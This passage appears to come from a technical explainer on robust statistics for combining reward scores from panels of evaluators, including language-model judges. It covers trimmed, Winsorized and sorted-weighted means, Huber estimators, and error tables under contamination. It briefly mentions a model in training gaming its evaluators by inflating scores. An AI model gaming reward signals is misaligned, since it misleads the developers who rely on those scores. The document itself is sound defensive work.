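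Stronger assumptions about the tails reduce the contamination term σ√ε. *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage* (Catão, Resende and Orenstein, 2025) gives a general form that replaces it with ν_p ε^(1−1/p) for any p above 1. Here ν_p is the p-th root of the average of |X − μ|^p, where X is an honest signal and μ is its mean. At 1% contamination, √ε is 0.1, while the power of ε for p = 4 is about 0.03. Catão and colleagues note that earlier lower bounds show both the contamination term and the sampling term to be necessary, so the trimmed mean is optimal up to constants.

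At 95% confidence, the theorem does not apply to panels of fewer than 11 signals. α is 0.05 and ⌈ln 80⌉ is 5, so even without corruption the rule discards five signals from each end. With 11 signals, only the median remains. At 10% contamination the rule needs at least 13 signals, and with 13 it again reduces to the median. A smaller k may work well in a panel of five or seven, but this theorem cannot be used to justify it. With 1,000 signals and 5% contamination, k is 55 and 890 signals remain.

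### Clipping instead of discarding

Lugosi and Mendelson proved a similar guarantee for a rule that clips extreme signals instead of discarding them. It works as follows:

1. Split the signals into two halves of N signals each.
2. Calculate a fraction t = 8ε + 12 ln(4/α)/N.
3. Sort the second half and take the values at ranks tN and (1 − t)N as the lower and upper cut-offs.
4. Replace every signal in the first half that lies outside the cut-offs with the nearer cut-off.
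5. Average the first half.

Splitting the sample keeps the cut-offs independent of the uncorrupted signals they apply to, which simplifies the proof, but only half of the signals enter the average. The error exceeds 10σ√t with probability at most α. If ε is unknown but has a known upper bound, the same guarantee holds with that bound in place of ε.

The constants in this rule suit a proof better than a small experiment. The lower cut-off is below the upper one only if t is less than 1/2, which requires a contamination rate below 1/16. At 95% confidence it also requires more than 210 signals, even if none are corrupt. The guaranteed error falls below σ only with more than about 10,500 signals, whereas Chebyshev's inequality guarantees an error of at most σ for the plain mean of 20 uncorrupted signals at the same confidence. The clipped mean may perform much better than its guarantee, but the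 theorem doesn't show by how much. It is mainly useful for large samples. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) builds a reinforcement-learning algorithm on it.

The Winsorized mean is a simpler version of clipping that takes its cut-offs from the signals it averages. It replaces the k lowest signals with the next lowest and the k highest with the next highest. In the seven-evaluator example with one corrupt score, setting k = 1 changes the 10 to 6.5 and the 5.4 to 5.7. The result is 6.07, almost the same as the trimmed mean of 6.06.

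The two rules differ more if k is too small. With two corrupt scores and k = 1, Winsorizing replaces the highest score, a 10, with another 10, but still raises the lowest honest score. The Winsorized mean is therefore 7.21, slightly worse than the plain mean of 7.19, while the trimmed mean is 6.92.

Clipping can also be less precise than trimming on honest scores. Bickel found that for symmetric distributions with a single peak, the Winsorized mean's efficiency relative to the mean can be as low as one third, however small the clipped fraction. The trimmed mean's efficiency is at least 83% when t is 5%. Every clipped score takes the value of the cut-off, so an imprecise cut-off affects all of them.

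Catão and colleagues treat discarding and clipping as versions of one method. The method starts with a rough estimate, such as the median, shrinks the signals' large deviations from it, and adds the average of the resulting deviations to the estimate. Clipping caps large deviations, while a rule close to trimming sets them to zero. Other versions increase the shrinkage gradually with the size of the deviation. The total amount of shrinkage in their theorem still depends on ε, so even a smoother rule requires choosing how much to shrink.

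### When the contamination rate is unknown

The simplest solution is a fixed trimming fraction. *Empirical likelihood for generalized smoothly trimmed mean* (2024) cites the statistician Rand Wilcox's recommendation to trim 20% from each end for general use. Rounding down gives k = 1 for panels of five to nine, but k = 0 for panels of three or four, which leaves the plain mean. In the paper's simulations, 95% confidence intervals based on the trimmed mean missed their stated coverage when contamination left a gap in the distribution. Reward signals may have such a gap if corrupt scores cluster at 10 and honest ones near 6.

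Bickel suggested the Hodges–Lehmann estimate, which needs no trimming fraction, for cases where the amount of contamination is uncertain. It is the median of the averages of all pairs of signals, including each signal paired with itself. It is at least about 90% as efficient as the mean with 5% trimmed from each end, and can be far more efficient. In the panel of seven, it gives 6.08 with one corrupt score and 6.43 with two. Both are within the range of the honest scores, but 6.43 is further from 6 than the trimmed mean of 6.23 with k = 2.

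Another approach is to choose k from the data. In 1971, Jaeckel proposed estimating the variance of the trimmed mean for each trimming fraction, using the formula above, and picking the fraction with the smallest estimate. This makes sense if the distribution is symmetric, because every trimmed mean then estimates the same value and they differ only in precision. If the corrupt scores are all on one side, the trimmed means have different biases, which the variance does not measure.

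The method also fails with small panels. With seven scores and k = 3, clipping turns every score into the median, so the estimated variance is zero and the method always chooses the median. Excluding k = 3 prevents this, but the estimate for k = 2 still depends on only three scores.

Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, compare the results for several assumed contamination rates. Their method requires a known error bound f(β) that holds whenever the true rate is at most β. Suppose that a large panel gives these results:

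| Assumed rate β | Estimate | Error bound f(β) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.0 | 1.2 | 4.8 to 7.2 |
| 20% | 6.1 | 0.5 | 5.6 to 6.6 |
| 10% | 6.3 | 0.25 | 6.05 to 6.55 |
| 5% | 7.1 | 0.15 | 6.95 to 7.25 |

The method starts with the highest rate and works down as long as all the intervals share a point. The first three do, but the fourth lies above the second and third, so the method stops at 10% and returns any point from 6.05 to 6.55.

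If the true rate is in the table, every interval for that rate or a higher one contains the true value. The method cannot stop before reaching that rate, so the returned point and the true value both lie in the interval for the true rate. They are at most 2f apart, where f is the error bound at that rate. Jain and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a smaller factor than 2 from these inputs. A simpler version that compares the estimates in pairs has a factor of 3. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) uses a similar search with the same factor of 3, and notes that the search makes the estimator less than fully efficient in large samples.

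The error bound usually depends on σ, so these methods require knowing the level of honest noise instead of ε. If σ is known, Jain and colleagues describe an even simpler rule, which is to remove the signal furthest from the mean, recalculate the mean, and repeat until the average squared deviation is of order σ². Suppose σ = 0.4 in the panel of seven, and removal stops when the average squared deviation is at most 0.16. When one score is corrupt, the rule removes only the 10 and gives 5.95. When two are corrupt, it removes both and gives 6.06. A developer could estimate σ by having trusted evaluators score a sample of responses, if they disagree about as much on the responses used in training.

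If neither σ nor ε is known, no rule can achieve an error proportional to σ√ε in every case. Suppose 90% of a very large panel answers 6 and the remaining 10% answers 10. If that 10% is corrupt, the honest evaluators all agree, so σ is 0 and the true mean is 6. If every evaluator is honest, ε is 0 and the true mean is 6.4. Because σ√ε is zero in both cases, the rule would have to return both 6 and 6.4 for the same scores. This is Jain and colleagues' impossibility proof with the numbers changed.

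*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) found less sensitivity to the assumed corruption rate in an experiment on high-dimensional data. The true rate was fixed at 20% while the assumed rate varied from 1% to 46%. Most methods performed almost identically throughout, including one that trims each coordinate separately. A corrupted vector can be far from the others without being extreme in any single coordinate, which may be why the amount of trimming mattered little. A reward signal is a single number, so this result does not show that under-trimming is safe for a panel of evaluators.

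A good estimate may still lack a useful error margin. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) proves that, for bell-curve noise under Huber's model, a confidence interval that stays valid when ε is unknown must be exponentially wider than one that uses the true ε. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) explains the difficulty. The error bound of a robust estimate depends on ε, so turning that bound into an interval requires knowing ε.

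*Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (2026) shows that not knowing ε still requires wider confidence intervals even if corruption only shifts a signal's average and leaves its bell-curve noise unchanged. The best rate for estimating the value stays the same. If σ is also unknown, no valid interval can be shorter than order σn^(−1/8). Ignoring constants, this is 0.18σ with a million signals, compared with 0.001σ for the mean of uncorrupted ones. Training can proceed with the estimate alone, but a developer who wants to know whether one response is reliably better than another also needs the interval.

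## Sorted weights: rules that treat high and low scores differently

The mean, the median and the trimmed mean treat high and low scores alike. They belong to a wider family of rules that need not do so. Let x_(i) be the i-th lowest of n signals, which statisticians call an order statistic. A sorted-weighted rule gives each order statistic a fixed weight and adds them up:

T = w₁x_(1) + w₂x_(2) + … + w_n x_(n), where w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n = 1.

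These rules assign weights by rank, so an evaluator's influence depends on where its score falls among the others. Statisticians call them L-estimators. The table lists the weights for seven signals. Its last two columns show how many corrupt scores each rule tolerates when corruption only raises scores and when it only lowers them.

| Rule | Weights, lowest score to highest | Inflated scores tolerated | Deflated scores tolerated |
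|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/7, 1/7, 1/7, 1/7, 1/7, 1/7, 1/7 | 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | 0, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 2 | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Median | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Second-lowest score | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the lowest three | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Minimum | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 0 |

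The second-lowest score is a lower quantile. The j-th lowest of k values roughly estimates the j/(k + 1) quantile (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *OrderGrad*), so the second-lowest of seven is close to the 25th percentile.

Parmas and colleagues use the same family as a training objective, but they sort the rewards that a model earns over several attempts. Changing only the weights turns the objective from average reward into median reward, the average of the worst attempts or the best of k attempts. Putting weight on the high ranks encourages a model to find rare, excellent answers. But when the scores come from several evaluators judging one response, the same weighting favours whichever evaluator overrates the response.

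### Counting the zeros at each end

The number of inflated scores a rule tolerates equals the number of zero weights at the top. To see why, suppose that corruption raises m scores. Among the i + m lowest original scores, at least i are unchanged, so the new i-th lowest score cannot exceed the old x_(i+m). With no negative weights, the result is therefore at most

w₁x_(1+m) + w₂x_(2+m) + … + w_(n−m) x_(n),

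provided that the top m weights are zero. In effect, m inflated scores can move each weight up by at most m ranks. If corruption raises one score more than there are zeros at the top, a raised score gets a positive weight and can push the result arbitrarily far. The same argument in reverse covers deflated scores. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, use a similar step in their proof. They bound the trimmed mean of corrupted data by a mean of the clean data that discards more scores at one end than at the other.

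At least one weight must differ from zero, so a rule can divide at most n − 1 zeros between the highest and lowest scores. With seven signals, the median gives zero weight to the three highest and three lowest scores, while the minimum gives zero weight to the six highest. A rule with n − 1 zeros can tolerate another inflated score only by tolerating one fewer deflated score.

The breakdown point does not reflect this difference, because it allows corruption in either direction. With seven scores, it is 1/7 for both the minimum and the mean, although the minimum withstands six inflated scores.

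### Which way the errors point

Asymmetric weights make sense when corruption mostly pushes scores in one direction. Gaming mostly pushes them up, because a model in training gains nothing from scores that are too low.

Language-model judges can also give scores that are too high even when no model has been trained against them. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge model-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students in *Beyond Consensus*. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

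The researchers therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. On a pass/fail scale, the j-th lowest score is a fail exactly when at least j judges fail the comment, so this veto uses the fourth-lowest score, and a veto by a single judge would use the minimum. If each judge independently accepted 96% of valid comments, the minimum would reject about 44% of them.

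The researchers measured how well each rule estimated the share of each model's comments that were valid. The largest error was 17.6 percentage points for the worst single judge and, after the researchers repaired many unreadable judgements, 4.8 for a majority vote and 2.8 for the veto. Before the repair, 9.7% of judgements were missing and the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points, while the veto was about as accurate as it was after the repair. The veto in effect counts a missing judgement as a pass, whereas a rule that requires a fixed number of passes counts it as a fail. This difference has a large effect when few comments are invalid.

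These figures make the veto look better than it would be as a reward signal. It accepted 95.5% of valid comments but rejected only 30.9% of invalid ones, compared with 19.2% for the majority. About 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so wrongly rejected comments lower the estimated share of valid comments by about 4.2 points and wrongly accepted ones raise it by 5.2. These errors nearly cancel in the overall estimate, but not when the veto scores a single response. Choosing four as the threshold also required human labels.

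Low scores can be corrupt too. If each of seven judges independently has a 5% chance of failing and returning zero, the minimum is zero for 30% of responses. The second-lowest score is zero for 4%, and the third-lowest for 0.4%. If software can recognise a failed judgement, leaving it out avoids the problem. That doesn't help against a saboteur who deliberately marks down a good response, because a single low score sets the minimum.

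### When most scores are inflated

Knowing the direction of corruption removes the requirement that fewer than half of the evaluators be corrupted. If three evaluators score a response near 5 and three score it near 9, and corruption only raises scores, the honest group is the one near 5.

In *Estimating minimum effect with outlier selection*, Carpentier, Delattre and colleagues (2018) analyse this one-sided problem. Their example is estimating a city's background pollution level from many sensors, some of which read high because of local sources. They assume that uncorrupted readings follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation σ and that corrupted ones tend to be higher. Their rule takes a low quantile of the readings and adds the distance that quantile should lie below the curve's centre, which is 1.28σ for the 10th percentile.

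If a fraction ε of the scores is inflated well above the rest, the q-th quantile of all scores is the q/(1 − ε) quantile of the uncorrupted scores. These two quantiles are close together in the lower tail of a bell curve. With 10% of scores inflated, the large-sample error is 0.14σ for the median, 0.06σ for the corrected 10th percentile and 0.04σ for the corrected 1st percentile. With 60% inflated, the median fails completely, while the corrected percentiles are off by 0.61σ and 0.37σ.

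A lower quantile has less bias but more variance, so a larger sample allows a lower quantile. For a fixed rate of one-sided corruption, the error therefore approaches zero as the number of signals, n, grows, whereas two-sided corruption leaves a permanent bias. With half the scores inflated, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(ln n), so going from a thousand signals to a million reduces it by only about 29%. Carpentier and colleagues prove that no rule achieves a faster rate without further assumptions about the inflated scores.

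The correction also requires an accurate estimate of σ, the standard deviation of the honest noise. Overestimating σ by 5% adds an error of 0.12σ to the corrected 1st percentile, which is more than its advantage over the median at 10% corruption. A few honest but unusually harsh judges would distort a low quantile too, because the honest scores would no longer follow a bell curve.

The same idea works with the minimum of a small panel. With seven honest, normally distributed scores, the minimum is on average 1.35σ below the true value, so the corrected rule adds 1.35σ to the minimum. In the seven-evaluator example, where σ is 0.4 and one score is a corrupt 10, the rule gives 5.94. The table shows the average error when the inflated scores are above all the honest ones.

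| Inflated scores out of seven | Median | Corrected minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20σ | 0.08σ |
| 2 | 0.50σ | 0.19σ |
| 3 | 1.03σ | 0.32σ |
| 4 | no limit | 0.51σ |
| 5 | no limit | 0.79σ |
| 6 | no limit | 1.35σ |

The minimum is much noisier than the median. With one inflated score, the median still has the smaller mean squared error, but with two or more, the corrected minimum does better.

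### Downward bias on honest scores

Without a correction, rules that favour low ranks return scores that are too low even when every evaluator is honest. Their bias is the weighted sum of the expected order statistics. *Low Moments for Small Samples* (Hastings, Mosteller and colleagues, 1947) tabulates these expected values for samples of up to ten, along with the variances and covariances. The results for seven honest scores with bell-curve noise are as follows.

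| Rule | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.143σ² |
| Median | 0 | 0.210σ² |
| Average of the lowest six | −0.23σ | 0.150σ² |
| Second-lowest score | −0.76σ | 0.257σ² |
| Average of the lowest three | −0.82σ | 0.208σ² |
| Minimum | −1.35σ | 0.392σ² |

The average of the lowest three scores is about as precise as the median and tolerates one more inflated score, but it tolerates no deflated ones.

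A bias that is the same for every response does no harm when only comparisons matter. Best-of-n selection picks the same response, and the advantages used in reinforcement learning don't change, because subtracting the group's mean removes the bias. The bias does matter if a developer uses a fixed threshold, such as accepting every response that scores above 6.

The bias is rarely the same for every response, because it is proportional to σ, and honest evaluators disagree more about some responses than others. Suppose response A deserves 6.5 and its honest scores have a standard deviation of 1, while response B deserves 6.0 and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.4. The minimum of seven scores averages 5.15 for A and 5.46 for B, so it usually ranks the worse response first. The average of the lowest three puts them almost level, at 5.68 and 5.67. In general, a rule with bias −cσ reverses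 the expected order of two responses when

c(σ_A − σ_B) > θ_A − θ_B,

where θ_A and θ_B are the true values and A is the better response.

Such a rule therefore penalises disagreement, which is useful if evaluators disagree because a response has fooled some of them, but harmful if the response is simply hard to judge. The penalty can also be smaller for nearly perfect responses, because their scores bunch up at the top of the scale.

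The bias also grows with the size of the panel. The minimum of five scores lies 1.16σ below the truth on average, compared with 1.35σ for seven. If two of seven judges fail and the program leaves them out, the response's score rises by 0.19σ on average, even though the response is no better.

### Weights that minimise variance

On honest data, the most precise weights follow from the covariances of the order statistics. These covariances matter because sorted scores are not independent: if the lowest score is high, the second-lowest must be at least as high. Let V_ij be the covariance of x_(i) and x_(j) when σ = 1. The variance of the rule is then

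σ² Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j V_ij.

When the variance of T is at its minimum, every order statistic has the same covariance with T. Otherwise, moving a little weight from an order statistic with a higher covariance to one with a lower covariance would reduce the variance. This condition and the requirement that the weights sum to one determine the weights. For symmetric noise, the weights are also symmetric, so the rule is unbiased. For lopsided noise, the weighted sum of the expected order statistics must also be constrained to zero. Adatia (2008), in *Exact Values of Expected Values, Variances and Covariances of Order Statistics*, credits this approach to a 1952 paper by Lloyd.

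For bell-curve noise, each row of covariances adds up to 1. With six signals, for example, the manual for the NAG numerical software library lists the covariances of the lowest score with all six order statistics as 0.416, 0.209, 0.139, 0.103, 0.077 and 0.056. Equal weights therefore give every order statistic the same covariance with T, so the best sorted-weighted rule is the mean.

Other kinds of noise lead to different weights. For uniform noise, the best rule averages only the lowest and highest scores. With seven signals its variance is 0.083σ², compared with 0.143σ² for the mean, but it puts all its weight on the scores that corruption is most likely to affect. For the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, the best weights in large samples are negative outside the middle half of the scores. Raising an already high score would lower the result, which is a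 strange property in a reward. If some scores may be corrupt, minimising variance on uncorrupted data is therefore a poor way to choose weights.

Dixon found in *Estimates of the Mean and Standard Deviation of a Normal Population* that simple weights lose little efficiency compared with the optimal ones on bell-curve data. Suppose a developer expects at most one inflated score in seven and no deflated ones. Replacing the highest score with the second-highest and taking the mean gives weights of 1/7 for the five lowest ranks, 2/7 for the sixth and 0 for the top. The variance is 0.148σ², 4% above the mean's, and the bias is −0.08σ. In the seven-evaluator example, this rule gives 6.03. The rule is slightly more precise than the trimmed mean with k = 1, which also guards against a deflated score.

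### Smoothly declining weights

A trimmed mean gives a score either full weight or none. Weights can also fall off gradually towards the ends of the sorted list, for example 1/16, 2/16, 3/16, 4/16, 3/16, 2/16 and 1/16. With bell-curve noise, these weights are 96% as efficient as the mean.

In *Robust Estimation of Location* (1967), Crow and Siddiqui compared such linearly weighted means with trimmed means and other rules, looking for one that would work well for several noise distributions, from the bell curve to the Cauchy distribution. In large samples, the best trimmed mean and the best linearly weighted mean were both at least 82% as efficient as the best rule for each distribution. A combination of the median and two other order statistics reached 80%. By this measure, smooth weights have no clear advantage over trimming.

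Smooth weights can also favour low scores. Weights running from 7/28 for the lowest score down to 1/28 for the highest give 5.97 in the example with one corrupt 10, because the downward bias offsets the inflation. With two corrupt scores, they give 6.41. Since no weight is zero, a single corrupt score can shift the result without limit if the scale is unbounded. Changing the corrupt 10 in the first example to 1000 raises the result to 41.3. Clipping each score to a fixed range first prevents this.

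Decision theorists know the same family as ordered weighted averages, which Ronald Yager introduced in 1988. Yager required every weight to lie between 0 and 1, so raising a score can never lower the result. He also measured how far a rule leans towards high scores. For scores sorted from lowest to highest, this measure is

(0·w₁ + 1·w₂ + … + (n − 1)·w_n)/(n − 1).

This measure of leniency is 0 for the minimum, 1 for the maximum and 1/3 for the declining weights above. The mean and the median both score 1/2, although in a panel of seven the mean tolerates no corrupt scores and the median tolerates three. The measure therefore does not show how well a rule resists corruption.

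### Weights tied to evaluators or to distance

A sorted-weight rule gives the same result if two evaluators' scores are swapped. A rule that gives more weight to evaluators with a good record does not have this property, and it needs data on each evaluator, such as the error rates that Jain, Ahmed and colleagues estimated for each judge from human labels.

M-estimators instead weight a score by its distance from the centre. They choose T to minimise the sum of a penalty on each deviation x_i − T. A squared penalty gives the mean, and an absolute penalty gives the median. Huber's compromise between the two is also an M-estimator. Capping each deviation at ±cσ amounts to taking a weighted average in which each score has a weight proportional to

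min(1, cσ/|x_i − T|).

Since the weights depend on T, a program has to find them by repeated calculation.

With σ = 0.4 and c = 1.345, Huber's rule gives 6.06 in the example with one corrupt score, the same as the trimmed mean with k = 1. The corrupt score of 10 gets about 2% of the total weight. If the seventh evaluator had answered 6.3 instead, Huber's rule would have given full weight to every score except the 5.4, which would have received 88% of full weight. The trimmed mean would still have discarded the lowest and highest scores. With two corrupt scores, Huber's rule gives 6.28 and the trimmed mean with k = 1 gives 6.92.

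Huber's rule needs an estimate of σ instead of a number of scores to discard, and that estimate must also resist corruption. The ordinary standard deviation of the seven scores is 1.57, almost four times too large. *Robust estimators* describes a common alternative, the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the scores' distances from their own median. Multiplying it by 1.48 makes it match σ for a bell curve. In the example, this gives 0.44.

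## Which rule has the smallest error under which conditions

Mean squared error combines a rule's bias and variance, so we can use it to compare the mean, the trimmed mean and the median directly. Which rule has the smallest error depends on the number of signals, the contamination rate, the size of the corrupting shift relative to the noise in the uncorrupted signals, and the direction of that shift. For seven signals, printed tables of order statistics are enough to calculate the errors.

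### One corrupt score in seven

Suppose six evaluators have independent bell-curve errors with standard deviation σ, and the seventh always reports θ + Δ, where θ is the true value. The corrupt score moves the mean by Δ/7. The honest scores add a variance of 6σ²/49, so the mean squared error of the mean is

(Δ² + 6σ²)/49.

The errors of the other rules can be calculated from the expected values and covariances of the order statistics. The software described in *orderStatMoments* (Wu and Tong, 2026) computes these for any sample size. The calculation works with little change when one corrupt score is far above the rest. That score always ranks seventh, and *Order Statistics in Outlier Models* (Türkyılmaz, 2009) shows that the other six ranks then have exactly the same distribution as the sorted scores of a clean panel of six.

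For the trimmed mean with k = 1, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The rule discards the corrupt score and the lowest honest score, and averages the other five.
2. The expected values of the six sorted honest errors sum to zero, and the lowest is −1.267σ. The other five therefore sum to 1.267σ, which gives a bias of 1.267σ/5 = 0.253σ.
3. Each row of the covariance matrix in the NAG manual sums to 1, so all 36 entries sum to 6. Deleting the row and column of the lowest score removes 2 − 0.416, because the two share one entry of 0.416. That leaves 4.416, and dividing by 5² gives a variance of 0.177σ².
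4. The mean squared error is 0.253²σ² + 0.177σ² = 0.241σ².

The median is the fourth-lowest of the six honest scores. Its bias is 0.202σ and its variance is 0.246σ², so its error is 0.287σ². With k = 2, the trimmed mean averages the third, fourth and fifth honest scores, and its error is 0.245σ².

Setting these errors equal to the mean's shows that the mean has a smaller error than the trimmed mean until Δ is about 2.4σ, and a smaller error than the median until Δ is about 2.8σ. The 2.4σ figure is slightly too high because an honest score sometimes exceeds a corrupt one that is only 2.4σ above the truth. Allowing for this lowers it to about 2.35σ.

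In the running example, the corrupt 10 lies 4 points above the true value of 6, and σ is 0.4, so Δ is 10σ. The mean's squared error then averages 2.16σ², nine times that of the trimmed mean with k = 1. Guttman and Smith (1969), in *Investigation of Rules for Dealing With Outliers in Small Samples*, define a rule's "protection" as the fraction by which it reduces the mean squared error when a biased value is present. Relative to the mean, protection is 89% for k = 1 and 87% for the median. On a clean panel, k = 1 increases the error by 8% and the median increases it by 47%. Although the median has the smaller bias, light trimming therefore has the smaller error when at most one score in seven is corrupt.

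### Two corrupt scores

The same calculation works for two corrupt scores, using the tables for five honest scores instead of six. The next table gives mean squared errors, in units of σ², when the corrupt scores are far from the truth. "No limit" means the error keeps growing as the shift grows.

| Rule | None corrupt | One inflated | Two inflated | One inflated, one deflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
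| Mean | 0.143 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | 0.155 | 0.241 | no limit | 0.200 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 2 | 0.175 | 0.245 | 0.551 | 0.227 |
| Median | 0.210 | 0.287 | 0.557 | 0.287 |
| Average of the lowest five | 0.340 | 0.241 | 0.200 | no limit |

Two inflated scores move the mean by 2Δ/7, so its error is (4Δ² + 5σ²)/49. The bias term is four times as large as with one corrupt score. The trimmed mean with k = 2 beats the mean once Δ exceeds about 2.3σ, and the median beats it at a slightly larger Δ. Both have an error of about 0.55σ², more than half that of a single honest evaluator, because they discard honest low scores and keep honest high ones.

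When two evaluators inflate their scores by 10σ, the trimmed mean with k = 1 still includes one inflated score, and its error is 5.1σ², compared with 8.3σ² for the mean. If a third evaluator also inflates its score, only the median stays within the range of the honest scores, and its error rises to 1.55σ².

The error depends heavily on the directions in which the corrupt scores shift. When the two corrupt scores are the highest and lowest, trimming one score from each end leaves the five honest scores, and the error falls to σ²/5. The error of the mean also falls, because opposite shifts partly cancel. If each corrupt evaluator independently shifts its score up or down by Δ with equal probability, the expected squared bias of the mean is 2Δ²/49, half of what it is when both shifts go the same way.

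A developer who knows that corruption only raises scores can get a smaller error with asymmetric weights. When two scores are inflated, the average of the lowest five has an error of 0.200σ², just over a third of the error of the best symmetric rule in the table. On clean data its error is 0.340σ², more than half of which comes from downward bias. A single deflated score can still move this average without limit.

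### Moderate shifts and unreliable evaluators

A corrupt evaluator may also have ordinary noise on top of its shift. *Permanents, Order Statistics, Outliers, and Robustness* (Balakrishnan, 2007) gives exact errors for this case with ten signals, one of which comes from a bell curve shifted by λ. The errors below are in units of σ², and λ is in units of σ.

| Shift λ | Mean | Trimmed mean, k = 1 | Trimmed mean, k = 2 | Median |
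|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.113 | 0.138 |
| 1 | 0.110 | 0.115 | 0.123 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.140 | 0.133 | 0.138 | 0.165 |
| 3 | 0.190 | 0.145 | 0.146 | 0.171 |
| 4 | 0.260 | 0.149 | 0.147 | 0.171 |

The mean has a smaller error than the trimmed mean with k = 1 up to a shift of about 1.6σ, and a smaller error than the median up to about 2.6σ. The crossover for k = 1 comes earlier than in the panel of seven, mainly because the corrupt score's noise adds to the mean's variance. Beyond a shift of 3σ, k = 1 and k = 2 have nearly the same error. Balakrishnan also tested Winsorized means and smoothly weighted means. When the corrupt score is very far from the others, the lightly trimmed, Winsorized and linearly weighted means have errors between 0.147σ² and 0.158σ², compared with 0.172σ² for the median.

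An evaluator can also be unbiased but unusually erratic. If one of the ten has twice the usual standard deviation, the error is 0.130σ² for the mean and 0.121σ² for the trimmed mean with k = 1. If it has three times the usual standard deviation, the error is 0.180σ² for the mean, 0.160σ² for the median and 0.130σ² for the trimmed mean. Light trimming also works well in large samples. Hampel reports that, for Tukey's mixture, trimming about 6% keeps the efficiency above roughly 95% whenever up to 10% of observations have three times the usual standard deviation.

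### The chance of a corrupt majority

These calculations fix the number of corrupt scores, but under Huber's model that number varies from one response to the next. If each of n evaluators is independently corrupt with probability ε, the chance that exactly m of them are corrupt is

C(n, m) ε^m (1 − ε)^(n − m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m evaluators out of n. A contamination rate below one half therefore doesn't guarantee an honest majority. The table gives the chance of a corrupt one.

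| Contamination rate | 3 evaluators | 5 evaluators | 7 evaluators | 13 evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 12.6% | 6.2% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% | 22.9% |

If each evaluator is corrupted on 30% of responses, independently of the others, a panel of three has a corrupt majority on about 22% of responses and a panel of seven on about 13%. Reducing this to 4% takes 17 evaluators. If the evaluators always failed together, a panel of any size would have a corrupt majority 30% of the time.

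Adding one evaluator to an odd-sized panel does not help the median withstand more corrupt scores. For example, the median withstands two corrupt scores in a panel of either five or six. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (Park, Kim and Wang, 2019) shows that a median of 2k + 1 scores withstands k corrupt ones, while a median of 2k scores withstands k − 1.

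The same formula can guide the choice of k. Suppose a developer with seven evaluators wants more than k corrupt scores to occur less than 5% of the time. At a contamination rate of 5%, k = 1 is enough, because two or more scores are corrupt only 4.4% of the time. At 10%, the developer needs k = 2, with three or more scores corrupt 2.6% of the time. At 20%, the developer needs the median (k = 3), with four or more scores corrupt 3.3% of the time. At 30%, no value of k meets the target.

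Software failures are often rare enough for light trimming. Acharya and colleagues found that output from 13 language-model judges was unreadable an average of 0.59% of the time on one benchmark and 3.38% on another. At the higher rate, a panel of seven would have more than one such failure for about 2% of responses, so k = 1 would usually suffice. These rates don't include readable but badly inflated scores.

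### Averaging over the number of corrupt scores

Counting failures ignores how large the errors are. The table shows the average error across the possible numbers of corrupt scores, weighted by the probability of each number. There are seven evaluators, and every corrupt score lies 10σ above the truth, as in the running example. Errors are again in units of σ².

| Contamination rate | Mean | Trimmed mean, k = 1 | Trimmed mean, k = 2 | Median |
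|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 5% | 1.06 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 10% | 2.41 | 1.32 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 6.40 | 4.98 | 3.78 | 3.81 |
| 30% | 12.10 | 11.47 | 11.10 | 13.22 |

With shifts this large, the mean has the smallest error only if fewer than about 0.1% of scores are corrupt. From there to about 1.4%, k = 1 is best, and k = 2 is best up to about 5%. k = 2 becomes best at a rate as low as 1.4% because two corrupt scores, though rare, cause a very large error when the rule can discard only one.

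The median has the smallest error at corruption rates between about 5% and 20%, but at 30% its error is larger than the mean's. When four of the seven scores are corrupt, the median shifts by the full 10σ, while the mean shifts by only 4/7 of that. Because the errors are squared, the median's larger shift in these cases outweighs its advantage in all the others.

This reversal does not depend on the exact size of a large shift. As Δ grows, the mean squared error of the mean approaches (ε² + ε(1 − ε)/n)Δ², and that of the median approaches Δ² times the chance of a corrupt majority. For three evaluators, the two are equal at a contamination rate of 1/6, and the mean has the smaller error above that rate. The corresponding rate is about 24% for five evaluators and 29% for seven.

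Whether the mean is preferable at 30% corruption depends on how harmful large errors are. The panel of seven has at least one corrupt score 92% of the time, and each one moves the mean by 1.4σ. The median falls outside the range of the honest scores only 13% of the time. If all errors above some threshold are equally harmful, the median can be the better choice despite its larger mean squared error. Neither rule is accurate, since even the smallest error in the bottom row is eleven times that of a single honest evaluator.

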